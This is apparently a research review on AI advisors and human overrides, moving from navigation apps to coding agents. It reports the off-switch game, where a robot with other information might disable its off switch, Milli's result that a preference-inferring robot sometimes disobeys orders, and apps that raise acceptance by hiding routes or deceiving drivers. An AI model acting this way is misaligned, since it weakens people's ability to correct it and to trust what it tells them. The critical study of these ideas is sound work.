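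Overconfidence is therefore harmful. If the taxi is 95% sure when it should be 75% sure, and the passenger errs 20% of the time, it will ignore her. Under the correct probabilities, asking her would have been better by 0.6 minutes on average. Too much uncertainty is also harmful, because a taxi that was unsure of every route would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a route planner does.

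In their off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error as random mistakes that become rarer as more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers that assumption unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of error. In both versions, the human's decision is the robot's main source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

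*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of her orders. People sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences. A robot that has seen many orders can average out these mistakes, so it may recognise that the latest order is one. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model of her is correct, the robot does best by inferring her preferences and acting on them. It then serves her preferences better than a robot that always obeys, but it must sometimes disobey her to do so.

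An advisor that infers what people want from their orders eventually has a larger advantage over a simply obedient one with people who make more mistakes. But the advantage takes longer to appear, because these people's orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

The advantage depends on which features the robot's model of human preferences includes. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose among ten actions and estimated a human's preferences from her orders. When the model left out features that mattered to her, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it did with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

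For example, suppose the commuter rejected the 20-minute route because it went through a dark lane, but the app records only minutes and turns, so it updates by penalising turns more heavily. On another trip, it compares a well-lit route of 20 minutes and 8 turns with a route of 22 minutes and 3 turns that uses a different dark lane. Under the old weights, the well-lit route scores higher, at −21.6 against −22.6. Under the new weights, the dark route scores higher, at −20.2 against −21.0. Her override has therefore led the app to recommend a dark lane, which she was trying to avoid. If the app then imposed that route, she would be worse off than with one that had learned nothing but followed her choice.

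Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first several orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model could explain each one on its own. With the right features, some set of preferences should explain almost any single order. If many orders have no explanation, the model is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when none were.

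A similar check would work for routes if the app ruled out weights that reward extra minutes or turns. If the commuter takes a 25-minute route with nine turns when she could have taken a 20-minute route with eight, none of the remaining weights can explain her choice. She must have cared about something the app does not record, made a mistake, or found the faster route closed.

Navigation apps should usually defer to drivers because they leave out so much of what drivers care about. Following the recommended route often saves only a few minutes, and the driver may have seen something that the map does not show. An app should still warn her if she turns towards a bridge that its data show has collapsed, because that is a fact about the road rather than a matter of preference.

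### This trip and later trips

An advisor can accept an override without learning from it. If the commuter wants the main road today, the app can guide her along it without changing tomorrow's recommendation. But apps do not always accept overrides. A user in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems* chose a scenic route, and the app switched them back to the quickest one without notifying them.

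Waze's *Report road closures* describes a system that separates rerouting the driver who reports a closure from updating the map for other drivers. Waze reroutes the reporting driver immediately but shows the closure on the map only after more drivers report it, so a false report mostly inconveniences the person who made it. The closure disappears from the map when drivers start using the road again.

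The app needs more evidence to close a road on the map than to accept the commuter's choice. If it wrongly accepts her choice, she loses a few minutes on a road she chose, but a wrong closure could delay thousands of people who had no say in it.

An app can learn too much from an override. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss work by Orseau and Armstrong, who treat an interruption as a temporary change in what the machine does. Under certain limits on how often interruptions happen, some learning methods still learn the policy they would have learned without them. This would suit a driver who refuses a narrow street because she is in a rental car that day. But if the app treated every override this way, it would fail to learn what drivers know about closed roads and dark lanes.

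Sometimes the advisor should change its advice before the cause of an override is clear. Suppose a blocked road delays a driver by ten minutes and a detour adds three. If there is a 37% chance that the road is blocked, the average delay from taking it is 3.7 minutes, so the detour is slightly better. Once everyone takes the detour, however, the app no longer gets data on whether the road is open. Waze's method of removing closures relies on some drivers using the road anyway. A company could let an unconfirmed closure expire, or show the road as a second choice with a warning.

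Tomorrow's recommendation also depends on how likely the commuter is to accept it, which is a separate matter from why she deviated today.

### How companies find map errors

Mapping and ride-hailing companies pool deviations from many drivers to find mistakes in their maps. *Improving Uber's Mapping Accuracy with CatchME* describes one system, which calculates how well each GPS position fits each nearby road and how plausible each movement between positions is. If a car moves 50 metres but the shortest route on the map is two kilometres, the movement is implausible. The software finds the most probable sequence of roads for the whole trip. If even that sequence includes a very implausible movement, the map may be missing a road or contain a turn ban that does not exist. In San Francisco, the map wrongly banned a right turn from Fulton Street into 8th Avenue, and a driver who ignored the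 suggested detour exposed the mistake.

Illegal turns and poor GPS signals can look the same, so Uber's CatchME system combines anonymised data from tens of millions of trips and looks for cells of about 20,000 square metres where the same anomaly recurs. It discards tracks that pass through several buildings. Staff then examine and correct the errors. The system detected more than 28,000 errors in its first three months, though Uber gives no rate of false alarms.

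*Map matching when the map is wrong* (2018) uses similar reasoning. One car that seems to leave the road network may have a bad signal or be passing roadworks, but many similar tracks in one place are strong evidence of a map error. Repetition rules out random errors much better than shared ones. If a banned turn saves five minutes and the police rarely watch the junction, hundreds of drivers may make it even though the map is right.

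Waze therefore has map editors check routes that drivers often ignore. Wazeopedia's *Map problem*, a guide for these editors, lists an automatic report called "Suggested route frequently ignored", which appears when most users did not follow a recommended route. Editors look for missing connections and incorrect turn restrictions that would explain why Waze did not suggest the route most people took. If they find neither, they can leave the report open or mark it "Not Identified", which stops Waze from showing that problem at that location. The procedure is designed to find map errors, so if drivers avoid a street because it is dark, an editor may correctly find no error and close the report without anyone changing how Waze ranks the street.

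Waze colours its automatic reports by the number of drives that produced them: yellow for one to three, orange for four to seven and red for eight or more. The colours help editors set priorities, but the number of drivers who behaved as expected also matters, because eight unexpected drives out of ten are much stronger evidence of an error than eight out of ten thousand.

Companies also look for turns that drivers avoid. In a talk on automated error detection, the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek (2022) described how it compares suggested routes with the roads its drivers used. If two roads connect on the map but very few orders go from one to the other, as a share of the total, the map may be missing a turn restriction. Local staff write rules to filter out false alarms, and the system finds hundreds of possible problems a day for analysts to check.

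The navigation company Telenav has acted on such evidence before anyone confirmed it. Today Software Magazine's *A glimpse into the future of mapmaking with OSM* explains that Telenav inferred likely turn restrictions from how its customers drove and shared them with the volunteers who maintain OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. Where a restriction was most likely, Telenav also put a high penalty on the turn. A post on OpenStreetMap's website warned the volunteers to expect false positives and asked them to mark these as invalid. A penalty is a sensible interim measure because drivers can still use the turn if every alternative is much worse, and Telenav can easily remove the penalty.

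Some corrections concern who may use a road. *How GrabMaps Knows the Fastest Routes in Southeast Asia* reports that Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company, treats several drivers skipping the same road as a possible sign of a roadblock. Grab's maps must also account for tens of thousands of private subdivisions, most of them in Manila, where homeowners decide who can enter and when. Some drivers must leave documents at the gate and collect them on the way out, so Grab's software learned to route them out the way they came in, even if another gate offers a shorter route. In the United States, Lyft combines drivers' feedback with OpenStreetMap data to find gated communities, then directs drivers to an entrance they can use instead of the nearest one, according to InfoQ (2026).

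Even consistent deviations may reflect another app's advice. Lyft's *Under the Hood* reports that the company once calculated its own routes to set prices, while its drivers navigated with Google. Google gave them the fastest route, even when a toll saved only a minute or two. A driver who departed from Lyft's route might have been following Google's. If a thousand drivers took the same toll road because Google recommended it, their choices would not have been a thousand independent pieces of evidence against Lyft's map.

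## Advising drivers who may not comply

Suppose the commuter's default route across town takes 30 minutes. The app has found a 20-minute route along streets she has never driven and a 22-minute route mostly on roads she knows. Judging by her past choices, she would accept the first 30% of the time and the second 90%. Whenever she refuses, she takes her default.

| Recommendation | Chance she accepts | Expected time |
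|---|---|---|
| 20-minute route | 30% | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27.0 minutes |
| 22-minute route | 90% | 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 30 = 22.8 minutes |

The app should recommend the 22-minute route, even though the 20-minute route is faster, because it has the larger expected saving. The expected saving is the chance that she accepts the route multiplied by the time it saves, which gives 3 minutes for the faster route (30% of 10 minutes) and 7.2 minutes for the slower one (90% of 8 minutes). The app should recommend the faster route only if she would accept it more than 72% of the time.

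This depends on her accepting the two routes at different rates. If she accepted either one 30% of the time, the expected times would be 27.0 and 27.6 minutes, and recommending the faster route would again be better. Her overall acceptance rate alone therefore gives no reason to change what the app recommends.

Her reason for refusing also matters. If the 20-minute route includes a dark lane that she would drive six extra minutes to avoid, the 22-minute route is better for her even if she would accept both. But if she refuses only because the streets are unfamiliar, one good trip might change her mind. Suppose she would always take the 20-minute route after trying it once. On average, she would refuse it about 2.3 times before trying it, and lose about 17 minutes compared with being recommended the 22-minute route. She would then save 2.8 minutes a trip and make up the loss in about six trips.

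### Advice that takes several turns

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, analyse advice to people who make a series of decisions. They use a Markov decision process, in which a person in some state (for a driver, a junction) takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Their model adds a baseline, meaning what the person would do in each state without advice, and an adherence level θ, the probability that she follows the advice at each step:

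actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × baseline

If each decision is separate and θ is constant, partial compliance doesn't change the best advice. In a series of decisions it can, because following one instruction may take a driver somewhere her own habits lead to bad choices.

Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. A shortcut takes 20, but the driver has to leave the main road and later turn down an unmarked street. If she makes the first turn but ignores the instruction to make the second, she gets lost and takes 50 minutes. If the probability θ that she follows each instruction is 0.5, she stays on the main road half the time, completes the shortcut a quarter of the time and gets lost a quarter of the time. Her average is 32.5 minutes, which is longer than the 30 she would take if the app said nothing. The app should recommend the shortcut only if θ is above two-thirds.

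Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any level of compliance between 0 and 100%, the best advice for a fully compliant person can do worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin, depending on the problem. In their five-state example, such advice is harmful unless the person follows it at least 95% of the time.

The proposed remedy is to include the compliance level θ and the baseline in the calculation that produces the advice, which standard algorithms can still solve efficiently. This advice never does worse than the baseline on average, because the advisor can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. As compliance changes, the best advice changes in jumps. When compliance is high enough, the advisor can ignore the fact that it is imperfect, and if the baseline is the best advice at one level of compliance, it is also the best at every lower level. An advisor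 that knows only a range for θ should plan for the lowest value in that range.

The loss from ignoring partial compliance depends on people's habits. In a calculation about when to repair a machine, advice that ignored it fell up to 13.3% short of the achievable return if the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, and up to 4.0% short if the operator had more sensible habits. In a medical example, the largest loss ranged from almost nothing to 6.5%, depending on the usual dose. These are calculations on small, stylised problems, and nobody received the advice.

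Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite one test with real workers. Sun and colleagues studied Alibaba warehouses where software recommended a box size for each order and packers often chose another. The researchers changed the recommendation for orders where a packer was more likely than not to overrule it. Noncompliance fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

The model does not require a reason for people's deviations, and its best advice is the same whether they deviate at random or in the most harmful way possible. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mostly assume that the advisor has an accurate model of the world and the right goal, so no override can improve on the best advice. They also show that when both the advice and the baseline are flawed, a mixture of the two can do better than either. A delivery firm that estimated θ from couriers who leave the plan for good reasons would treat their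 local knowledge as noise and plan around it.

### Learning how drivers respond

An advisor rarely knows θ in advance, and θ may depend on the route and on how earlier advice turned out. The evacuation model by Guo, Shen and colleagues allows for both. Each traveller complies with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where

*x* = −0.20 − 2.00*T* + 1.10*F* + 1.00*R* − 0.70*C*

*T* is how much longer the recommended route should take than the default, in quarter-hours. *F* is how familiar the route is and *R* is the record of past advice, both from 0 to 1. *C* is the traffic already entering the route's roads, relative to their capacity. Guo and colleagues chose these coefficients for their simulated travellers, and the planner has to estimate them.

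Suppose a recommended route is three minutes slower than the default, which makes *T* 0.2, and that *F* is 0.5, *R* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.5. Then *x* is 0.2, and 55% of travellers comply. If the route were three minutes faster instead, 73% would comply.

The planner starts with 3,000 guesses at the coefficients, all equally weighted. Every 15 minutes it counts how many travellers took the routes it recommended, then multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of those counts if the guess were right. For example, it might have only two guesses, that 60% of travellers comply and that 30% do. If five out of ten travellers then took a recommended bypass, the probability of the first guess would rise from 50% to 66%. The planner learns only from advice that differs from the default, so a recommendation can be worth making partly to learn how travellers respond.

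The record *R* makes compliance depend on how earlier advice turned out. After each period, the planner calculates what share of the recommendations that differed from the default route took no more than 5% longer than it. It then moves *R* a fifth of the way towards that share. If every recommendation exceeds that limit, *R* drops from 0.6 to 0.48, and compliance in the example falls from 55% to 52%. Guo and colleagues describe credibility as a resource that the planner builds up or uses up with each recommendation. This assumes that travellers' trust depends on comparing their route with the one they didn't take, which real drivers can seldom do.

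Guo and colleagues tested the planner on part of the highway network of Eastern Massachusetts. Four groups, each with 1,053 people waiting at the start, had three hours to reach safety. Their default routes all shared one road, where an incident could cut capacity by 80%. The researchers scored the results by total travel time, plus a penalty of 5 hours for anyone still on the road at the end and 20 hours for anyone who had not set off.

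| Planner | Average cost (hours) |
|---|---|
| No guidance, so everyone takes the default | 27,020 |
| One plan based on the first departures, repeated throughout | 3,542 |
| Considers only current departures, but learns | 3,529 |
| Considers only current departures and knows the true coefficients | 3,505 |
| Plans for all three hours and learns | 3,318 |

Looking ahead reduced costs more than knowing how people would respond. Giving the short-sighted planner the true response coefficients lowered its costs by less than 1%. The planner that looked ahead, without those coefficients, had costs 5.3% lower than the short-sighted planner that had them. About 70% of that 5.3% came from a smaller penalty for people still on the road at the end, who averaged 203 instead of 230. In a separate comparison, planners that kept learning had costs about 3% lower than planners that kept their initial beliefs.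 That figure combines learning about compliance, road conditions and the record of past advice, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning about compliance.

Even the fixed plan achieved 99% of the best planner's reduction relative to no guidance. In this network, sending drivers away from the shared road mattered most.

*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* simulates drivers on a grid of 16 junctions who weigh time, risk, tolls and a penalty for ignoring advice. A model trained on 200 days of their choices was 86% accurate at predicting whether they would follow a recommendation. A planner then used the model to choose recommendations expected to bring traffic as close as possible to the pattern with the lowest total travel time.

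When the planner learned about drivers' compliance, total travel time was 42% lower than when drivers chose routes selfishly, but only 0.2% lower than when the planner wrongly assumed that everyone would comply. Knowing each driver's exact compliance probabilities would have cut travel time by another 0.1%. Learning about compliance also brought traffic 9% closer to the target pattern, so a planner can get closer to its target with hardly any benefit to drivers. The researchers expect larger gains on more complex networks.

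Neither study used choices made by real people. In the evacuation study, the simulated travellers followed exactly the kind of formula the planner assumed, so the planner only had to find five numbers. Real evacuees might respond to a neighbour's phone call or the smell of smoke, which the formula leaves out.

### When the advice serves other drivers

Both planners minimise total travel time, so they sometimes recommend a route that is slower for the driver who takes it. Suppose 100 commuters can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for every car on it. If everyone picks the fastest route, all 100 take the shortcut, which then also takes 30 minutes. If only 50 take it, they arrive in 20 minutes and the rest in 30, for an average of 25. This is the system-optimal split, but any of the 50 drivers on the main road could save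 about ten minutes by switching.

An advisor can sometimes remove this conflict if it knows something that drivers don't. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, use the term "obedient" for advice that is in each driver's own interest to follow, given what the advice tells her. For every recommended route *i* and alternative *j*, obedience requires

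Σ *p*(*s*) *q*(*i*|*s*) *t*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ Σ *p*(*s*) *q*(*i*|*s*) *t*ⱼ(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of road conditions *s*, *q*(*i*|*s*) is the share of drivers advised to take *i* in those conditions, and *t* is the travel time if everyone follows the advice. In words, route *i* must be at least as fast as any other, on average, over all the occasions when a driver is told to take *i*.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 minutes on clear mornings and 50 on the one morning in four when there is a crash, and only the app can tell which mornings those are. The main road takes 30 minutes. On clear mornings the app sends a random half of the drivers down the shortcut and the rest to the main road, and on crash mornings it sends everyone to the main road. Over 40 mornings, a driver can expect to be told to take the main road on 15 clear mornings and all 10 crash mornings. The shortcut would average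 32 minutes on those 25 mornings, so she should follow the advice. When the app recommends the shortcut, the morning must be clear, and she saves ten minutes by taking it.

The scheme cuts average travel time to 26.25 minutes, from 30 without advice. The average would also be 30 minutes if all drivers knew about every crash, because they would crowd onto the shortcut on clear mornings. The scheme works only if crashes happen on at least one morning in five. If they were rarer, a driver sent to the main road would do better to ignore the app, so the app would have to send more people down the shortcut for drivers to keep following its advice.

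To comply, drivers must also believe that others will follow the advice. In a computer experiment, Han, Timmermans and colleagues (2008, *Route choice under uncertainty*) found that people who expected congestion used recommendations to predict what other travellers would do. A driver sent to a shortcut might avoid it because she assumes the app has sent everyone there. She would need to know that the app's calculation already allows for those other cars.

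### Testing obedient advice on people

Zhu and Savla tested obedient advice on 33 students at the University of Southern California. Working alone at a computer, each student chose among three routes 100 times while software simulated the other drivers. Before each choice, students saw a recommended route, the expected travel times under five possible road conditions, and a rating of the advice based on earlier participants' reviews. They then saw the actual times and reviewed the recommendation. In theory, the advice would reduce total travel time by about 13% compared with letting drivers choose for themselves.

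Students followed the advice about 87% of the time. The rating started each session at 2.5 out of 5 and had risen to about 4.67 by the end of the last student's session. Students followed the advice more often when the rating was higher. A straight line fitted this relationship very well (*R*² = 0.95) after Zhu and Savla excluded the 4.8% of choices made at ratings between 2.6 and 3.9.

But the researchers had told students to make their chance of following the advice proportional to the rating. They also paid each student up to $10 extra for making choices similar to those of earlier participants, and nothing for arriving sooner. The correlation therefore mainly shows that students could follow the instructions, and is weak evidence that a good rating would make drivers on real roads more compliant. Even so, 21 of the 33 students said they had used a simpler rule, following the advice whenever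 the rating was above a threshold that averaged about 4.2.

The rise in the rating is also hard to interpret, because the slider for reviews was set to 5 until a student moved it. Only nine students gave fewer than half of their reviews the maximum score. If students judged the advice by its results, the rating should have been lower when the recommended routes had been much slower than the fastest ones. Zhu and Savla found no good fit for this relationship in the full data. They found a moderate fit (*R*² of 0.62) after discarding more than half of the data, using the best-fitting cut-offs of those they tried.

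The experiment also had no comparison group whose advice broke the obedience condition, so it can't show that students complied because the advice was in their interest. A stronger test would randomly assign people advice that meets or breaks the condition, set the displayed rating at random, and pay them for short travel times without telling them how to choose. Zhu and Savla suggest dropping the instructions and randomising the starting rating.

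### Accepting a slower route for others

If drivers can see that a recommended route is slower, the planner has to rely on their goodwill or reward them. Most of the evidence on goodwill comes from surveys and small experiments. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) list eight studies which found that fewer drivers comply when they have to give up more time.

*Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* describes one such survey, based on route choices from a real network, in which people also complied less when the sacrifice was larger. An explicit message advising the route that would relieve congestion worked better than information about a route that would reduce emissions. Since the message and the benefit both changed, the wording may not explain the difference. Survey respondents also don't have to make the sacrifice they agree to, and a driver who is late for work has a reason to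 be less generous.

The largest field trial took place in Amsterdam in 2015. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) reports that almost 20,000 people used Superroute, an app that spread drivers across several routes instead of sending them all along the fastest. Its advice could add up to three minutes to a trip. Most people used the app only to plan before leaving, but the researchers could measure compliance on nearly 16,000 trips. Drivers followed the advice on about half of these trips and followed it exactly on about a fifth. On the other compliant trips, they left the recommended route but still passed the main points where it differed from the alternatives.

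That figure comes from real driving, but it covers all the measured trips, including those on which the app recommended the fastest route. It therefore doesn't show that half of drivers will give up three minutes for strangers. Some drivers would have taken the recommended route anyway, and Wilmink and colleagues could not identify them because they could not observe which way drivers had meant to go. They found no measurable effect on traffic, because even thousands of users were too small a share of the cars on the road.

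How an app describes a slower route may also affect whether drivers take it. Samson (2020), in *Motivational Techniques that Aid Drivers to Choose Unselfish Routes*, showed drivers a mock navigation screen with a faster route and a slower one that would help traffic. They were most likely to choose the slower route when the trip was from home to work, the screen described the route's overall benefit in simple, positive terms, and it named familiar roads along the way. Naming familiar roads could help for reasons unrelated to generosity, since drivers often prefer roads they know.

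### When acceptance becomes the goal

A company can count accepted recommendations much more easily than it can tell whether drivers had better trips, so it might reward its software for acceptance. In the opening example, that would produce the worst advice. The commuter accepts the 20-minute route 30% of the time, the 22-minute route 90% of the time and her own 30-minute default every time. Software that maximised acceptance would therefore recommend the default, which saves her no time.

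It could also raise acceptance by controlling what she knows, for example by hiding a faster route or exaggerating the delay on her usual one. Even a well-meant design can mislead. One version of Samson's screen showed how many minutes drivers could gain from each route. If the faster route took 25 minutes and the slower one 28, the screen showed a three-minute gain for the slower route and none for the faster. The gain was hypothetical and depended on other drivers cooperating, but a driver could easily have thought she would save three minutes on that trip.

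Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say they aim for better results, not more compliance for its own sake. But they also prove that the best achievable result never gets worse as compliance rises, and suggest that trying to increase compliance is therefore always beneficial. That follows only if the advisor is right about the roads and shares the driver's goal.

One remedy is to score a recommendation by the trips of everyone who received it, including those who refused it. The company could randomly show similar drivers different recommendations and compare their average times, which would be 27.0, 22.8 and 30.0 minutes in the commuter's case. If it counted only drivers who accepted, the 20-minute route would look best, although most people refuse it. An app that manages traffic needs separate scores for the driver and the network, because a gain for one can hide a loss for the other. *Iterative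 Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) compares ways of advising drivers by both average congestion and the driver's own travel time.

An app can still get good outcomes by deceiving drivers. If it falsely told the commuter that every other road was closed, she would take the 20-minute route and the app would score very well. A score based on time would also leave out her dislike of the dark lane. She can protect herself better if the app shows her the alternatives and the drawbacks of each.

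Showing alternatives can also save time. Suppose the app displays both the 20-minute and 22-minute routes, and everyone who would accept the faster one would also accept the slower one. Then 30% of drivers take the faster route, 60% take the slower one and 10% keep to the default. The average trip takes 22.2 minutes, compared with 22.8 for the better single recommendation. This assumes that a second option doesn't confuse drivers, so the app should offer the choice before they set off.

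It is harder to show drivers how much time they would lose by following advice when that advice serves the network. The obedient scheme for the shortcut works because drivers don't know whether the morning is clear. If the app displayed current times, drivers it sent to the main road on a clear morning would see that the shortcut was ten minutes faster, and many would take it.

The planner could ask less of drivers by sending 85 down the shortcut on a clear morning and 15 along the main road. The shortcut would then take 27 minutes and the main road 30. The 15 would each travel three minutes longer than the others, the most that the Amsterdam app would add. The average would be 27.45 minutes, about half the possible improvement on 30. If the app rotated the slower route among all 100 drivers, everyone would gain over time, and it could honestly tell each driver how much longer her route would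 take that day. Some drivers would still refuse their turn on the main road and take the faster shortcut, so the app would need enough goodwill, or a small reward, to keep the others taking theirs.

The app can disclose its objective even if it doesn't display current times. The definition of obedience assumes that drivers know the rule that produces the advice, so the app could explain that it sends some people along the main road to keep the shortcut moving. Wang and Fielbaum's simulated ride-hailing drivers accepted far more of the platform's offers when they read its rules, but human drivers might accept fewer. If many people stopped taking a slower route once the app told them who benefited, their earlier compliance would have depended on not knowing this, and the company should not count it as willingness to help.

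## How far the findings apply to other AI advisors

Warehouse workers, judges and programmers also reject advice from software. The more closely their work resembles driving, the more the research on drivers helps explain those rejections.

### Four features of driving

Commuting has four features that few other settings combine. A commuter chooses between the same roads many times, so an app can compare her choices on different days. She already knows an alternative to the recommended route, her usual road. She finds out within the hour how long her trip took. She also wants to arrive quickly, which the app is designed to help her do, even if it weighs dark lanes or other people's delays differently than she does.

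| Setting | Repeated choices | Visible alternative | Quick outcome | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | Yes | Usual road | Within the hour | Mostly |
| Packing boxes | Yes | Other boxes | Minutes | Partly, as the software favours full boxes |
| Stocking vending machines | Yes | Current products | Days or weeks of sales | Partly, as changes mean extra work |
| Setting bail | Yes, but each defendant differs | Release or detention | Months, and only for people released | Partly |
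| Directing a coding agent | Tasks vary | Seldom | Minutes for tests, longer for security flaws | Mostly |
| Asking a chatbot a question | Seldom | Only if the user has an answer in mind | Often never | Mostly |

Each missing feature limits what an advisor can learn from an override. If choices don't repeat, the advisor can't check whether a rejection reflected a lasting preference. A rejection also may not reveal what the user would prefer. A programmer who deletes an agent's code may show only that it wasn't good enough, whereas a commuter who leaves the recommended route shows the app a road she likes better. When the outcome comes late or never, neither side learns who was right. If a worker's goals differ from the employer's, an override can be good for the worker and bad for the employer.

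### Overrides at work

Alibaba's warehouse packers are the closest comparison to drivers, and the company learned to plan for their overrides. Packers deviated on 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average, according to the working-paper version of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022). The researchers distinguish information deviations, in which a packer has information the software lacks and a better solution, from complexity deviations, which come from a dislike of complicated instructions.

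In their experiment, the adjusted recommendations reduced switches to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, according to the 2021 version. Because the researchers assigned orders at random, the new recommendations must have caused both this drop and the faster packing. But anticipating the switch could save time whether the packer knew that the items wouldn't fit or just disliked squeezing them in. The trial is good evidence that planning for overrides can help, but we can't tell from it how many of the overrides were right.

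Extra effort mattered more in a Japanese vending-machine business, where an algorithm recommended which drinks to stock. Kawaguchi found in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* that workers were reluctant on average to follow it, even though the firm rewarded them for higher sales, and they gave the added work as their main reason. They became more willing once the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account. Their forecasts may have improved the advice, or people may prefer advice they have contributed to. The algorithm may also have begun to recommend what they would have stocked anyway, which would raise agreement without raising compliance.

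Judges who set bail see the defendant in court, so they have information that the algorithm lacks. Yet Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A court learns whether a defendant misbehaves only if the judge releases them, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes, just as one would for a route nobody drove.

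Human discretion did better than an algorithm in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026), analysts in a field experiment were randomly given cases chosen by either their managers or an algorithm. Those given the algorithm's choices completed 5 percentage points fewer of their cases on time, possibly because managers knew which analyst suited which case. Managers could not override the algorithm, so the experiment measures the value of what they know, but not how well they would choose when to override.

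These results don't support a general rule about who should make the final decision. Most of the judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, but the agency would have lost something by removing its managers. A firm therefore needs to test overrides in its own setting, as it would for couriers who change the planned order.

### What counts as overriding a coding agent

Coding agents are AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands for a programmer. The programmer can refuse an action, stop the agent halfway, delete its code or repeat a request in different words. The override rate therefore depends heavily on which of these responses researchers count as overrides.

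Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject only 3% of its requests for permission to act but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with various agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Across all the agents, 41% of the code they wrote never reached the users' saved versions, although this includes code that the agents replaced themselves.

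Even people who use the same agent can have very different intervention rates depending on how they supervise it. Suppose one user reviews each action and rejects 3% of them. If the agent takes ten actions per turn, she will reject at least one in about 26% of turns. Another user who approves every action automatically and interrupts in 9% of turns may seem to intervene less, but could be stopping just as many mistakes.

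Researchers also have to decide which messages count as pushback. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts correcting, rejecting, interrupting and redirecting the agent, but not adding information that the agent could not have had. This exclusion makes sense for judging the agent's performance, but the excluded messages, like a driver's report that a road has closed, may be among the most useful for improving an advisor.

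Users who interrupt an AI agent don't always disagree with it either. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; in 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves; and in 5%, they changed the requirements. An agent that treated all of these as criticism of its code would often learn the wrong thing.

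### Do experienced users intervene less?

More experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions manually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking each action in advance and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

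That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The product also requires approval by default, so some of the change may come from users changing their settings. And the data cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February, a user would have needed about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start, while people who distrusted it may have left.

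Knowing the subject is different from being used to the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of decisions about what to do but 20% of decisions about how to do it. A typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. There was clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise.

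Experts gave the agent more to do and got better results, whereas the Seattle drivers' greater confidence in their home city did not help them. But Anthropic's model rated expertise from transcripts of the same sessions, partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. The comparison also doesn't show whether experts corrected the agent at the right moments.

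Researchers need to know how people respond when the agent is wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is direct evidence that a high approval rate can include missed errors, just as a high rate of following an app's routes can include drivers heading towards a closed road.

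The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the decline during sessions suggests that asking people to approve more actions can make each approval less informative. The higher rejection rate for plans may mean that people pay more attention to a few large decisions, though they may also reject a plan to refine it.

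Baumann and colleagues found another sign of weak scrutiny. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. But an automated scan found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the mostly agent-written code and 0.15 in the jointly written code. The projects may have differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that closer checking would have removed the extra vulnerabilities.

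### Models that give way when contradicted

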